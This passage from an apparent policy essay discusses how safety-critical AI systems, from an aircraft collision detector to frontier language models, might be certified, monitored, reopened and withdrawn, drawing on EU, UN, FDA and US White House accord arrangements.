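Here the applicant will probably fly the extra encounters and accept the restriction on airspace. If the detector misses nothing, the certifier can approve it with that limit. Approval without limits would require the detector to meet every criterion across the whole operating domain the applicant asked for.

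### What the certificate covers

The detector's certificate should identify the exact network installed in the airplane, for example by a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It should also specify the camera, the rule for combining images, the radio backup and the monitor, because the argument depends on all of them. If an airline replaces the receiver with a cheaper one, the certificate no longer covers the airplane, even though the detector is unchanged.

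The permitted actions matter just as much. This detector may only warn the pilot, so a false warning rate of 1% is merely annoying. If it could also steer, each false warning might cause a sudden, unnecessary turn that could injure passengers. The same network would then need a different limit on false warnings and a new certificate.

A product name is too vague to identify a certified general-purpose model, so the certificate would need to list the version, tools and users that the safety case specifies, along with the model's filters, standing instructions and any permission to fine-tune it.

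Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered approving an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as regulators already do with tyres and lights (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A supplier could then avoid having the system reassessed for each type of vehicle. But the requirements are hard to divide, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it would be unclear who was legally responsible. The British paper suggests still validating the system in actual vehicles. This is essential because software that leaves a small car enough room to stop may not leave enough for a loaded van.

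### What reopens the decision

Reopening a certificate means checking whether the record still supports it. The certifier may then leave it unchanged, narrow it, suspend it or withdraw it. Four kinds of event should trigger this check.

- **Retraining.** The certifier has no miss rate for the new network until the applicant has tested it.
- **Wider permissions.** A detector that gains control of the steering, or a language model that gains access to a company's servers, can do harm that the earlier case never considered.
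- **A broken assumption.** If traffic doubles, dangerous encounters will probably more than double, and a detector that has not changed at all may no longer meet its limit.
- **A serious incident.** If the airplanes really had one collision per billion hours, the chance of a collision in their first 10 million hours would be about 1%. A collision that early is therefore strong evidence that something in the argument is wrong.

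EU law has a similar list of grounds for reopening settled enforcement cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the EU's AI Office settle a case by accepting binding commitments from a company. The office may reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A certifier would also need the last of these grounds, for cases like the medical device laboratories.

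### Monitoring under UN Regulation No. 185

Ordinary use will reveal the detector's miss rate only slowly. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 30 dangerous encounters annually and need more than a century to accumulate 3,270. So the certifier has to watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as warnings that arrive later than they used to.

The UN's pending regulation on driverless vehicles relies heavily on this kind of monitoring. Manufacturers must keep checking and reporting on performance after deployment, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. The EU's existing approval rule already specifies which data from road use manufacturers must report to the approval authorities.

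A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs separates lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Researchers tested two measures on records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, they could identify the crash about 88% of the time using the distance to the vehicle ahead, and about 83% using the time left before a collision. Because crashes are so rare, most alarms from either measure would still be false. Such measures are more useful for detecting that a whole fleet has become riskier after an update.

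Governments and industry still disagree about what a manufacturer must report. One proposal for the guidance, posted by UNECE, would delete reduced safety margins and excessive exposure to hazards from the examples of reportable problems. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) suggests that a performance problem should be reportable only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026) would remove the word "expected" from the explanation so that the text does not imply an obligation.

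Narrowing the reports is practical, because a large fleet brakes hard thousands of times a day and an authority cannot investigate every instance. But under SAE's wording, the manufacturer decides whether a risk is unreasonable before the authority hears of it. It would be better for manufacturers to send counts of near misses and similar events automatically, and to write a full explanation only for the serious ones. The authority could then notice a trend that the manufacturer had dismissed.

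### Planned changes to medical devices

Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, by authorising a predetermined change control plan together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the tests that each new version must pass, and the risks the changes could create. If a new version follows the plan, the manufacturer may release it without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

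Approving a plan for later changes in advance works well when a small test can measure the failures that matter. The maker of an eye-screening system could plan to retrain it for a new camera, provided that each version still catches more than 85% of patients with the disease. A test on a few hundred new patients would give a useful answer. The aircraft detector would need about 3,270 encounters without a failure for every version, so a plan would save the applicant a new application but very little testing.

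The Netherlands has proposed a looser approach for vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs reports that regulators would assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, and would not have to re-approve each model update. A well-run company is less likely to release a bad update, but the proposal drops the most valuable part of the FDA's plan, the regulator's advance agreement to the permitted changes and the tests. For systems that could fail catastrophically, the certifier should require both the company assessment and the advance agreement.

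### Withdrawal under Article 44

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates under the EU's AI Act to five years for AI in products such as medical devices and four years for the Act's listed sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. The provider can renew a certificate after a new assessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body that issued the certificate must suspend, withdraw or restrict it, taking proportionality into account, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

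A certifier can reasonably set a deadline for correcting a minor error, but a deadline could leave a dangerous system in use while the provider works on the correction. If the failure could be catastrophic, the certifier should normally suspend the certificate first and restore it once the provider has shown that the correction works. California took this approach when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with no end date.

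Article 44 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it has little effect yet because the European Union has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those requirements apply, a certifier cannot find that a system has breached them. Article 44 would not cover the aircraft detector anyway, because the EU applies the Act's requirements to aircraft through its separate aviation law.

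The postponement also gives providers an incentive to avoid major safety improvements. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without a new certificate as long as the design does not change significantly. If it makes a major safety improvement after that date, it has to meet the full requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

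### Who should decide

A public authority can refuse an application without losing a customer, and it can order a product out of use, but it has other conflicts of interest. Officials are blamed for a crash they allowed but rarely for deaths that a delay caused, so they may be too cautious. They may also depend on the company's own experts. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf, and congressional investigators found that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns about the 737 MAX.

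A government may also want its own industry to succeed. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, described its goal as making "sure that we continue to win" and doing so responsibly. These aims can conflict when a safety test would delay an American model.

Private bodies can hire specialists more easily and work faster, but the applicant usually pays them and often chooses them, so a body that refuses too many applications may lose business to one that refuses fewer. The AI Act has some defences against this. Bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused or withdrawn, according to SpringLex's (2024) copy of the Act, so a rejected applicant cannot hide the refusal from another body. If a body loses its official designation, it must tell its customers within 10 days, and the national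 authority must assess the effect on certificates the body has already issued, according to *Article 36* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

For some high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises directly, the European Union requires the provider to apply to the Commission, which assigns the assessment to a private body and can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body. This is a good compromise, because the payment is much less of a problem when the provider cannot use it to reward a lenient assessor.

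Developers know their systems best and can test them before anyone else has access. They also lose the most if a certificate is refused, and outsiders may never learn what they decided to overlook. Self-assessment is acceptable for minor harms that users would soon notice, but when a failure could be catastrophic, someone else should decide whether to certify the system, using the developer's judgement as evidence.

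### The White House accord

In the United States, the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, still make that decision themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

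Each company in the accord agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single way of testing.

The White House has since given the companies until 31 December 2026 to form the internal teams, hire the outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by the same date.

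Outside auditors could find failures that a company's staff had missed or excused. But the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have to judge each company's controls against what that company meant them to do. The companies will also work out the standards among themselves. The accord doesn't give auditors the power to stop a release. MeriTalk reports that Kupor has suggested auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps its own power to verify and enforce. This arrangement would be closer to certification if the government could also block a release.

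Government testers also depend on the companies' consent. An order that Trump signed in June required a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but companies choose whether to take part, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Voluntary testing can still find serious problems, as AISI's has in Britain. But a company can decline the next review, and the public may not be able to tell whether it was busy or expected a bad result.

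### Certification that adapts to risk

Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, wants a more formal system that can change quickly. In October 2026 he told a summit in Dublin that certification should be "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and able to keep pace with the technology (The Indian Express, 2026). He said this was because researchers disagree on what the risks are and how large they are, and because ordinary regulation would struggle to keep up (The Irish Times, *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit*, 2026).

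Hassabis had already outlined a body under federal oversight, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers, that would test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* adds that the body would update its tests every quarter.

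Hassabis is right that the tests have to change. A law that had named AISI's Zero Energy network as the official test would already be out of date.

Flexible criteria have a serious weakness, though, because a body that can tighten a limit in three months can loosen it just as fast. The pressure to loosen it will be greatest when an important model has just failed. If developers supply much of the body's expertise, they will also influence what it considers proportionate. Frequent changes also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether models are becoming safer or the tests are becoming easier. According to The Indian Express, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same summit that AI needs law and regulation, and that some in the industry should get over their "allergy" to it.

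The plan also has no date for making the tests compulsory. Someone would first have to decide that they were effective enough, and companies that preferred the voluntary stage could always find another flaw in them. Thirty days may be too short as well, since AISI and Anthropic took about three months to publish their full analyses of what Mythos 5 did in AISI's July tests.

A certifier can keep much of the flexibility by replacing a test as soon as models become too capable for it, while a public authority sets the limit on harm and changes it only after publishing its reasons. No change that makes passing easier should apply to a model the certifier is already assessing. When a new test reveals a danger that the old one missed, the certifier should run that test on models it has already approved, because people are still using them.
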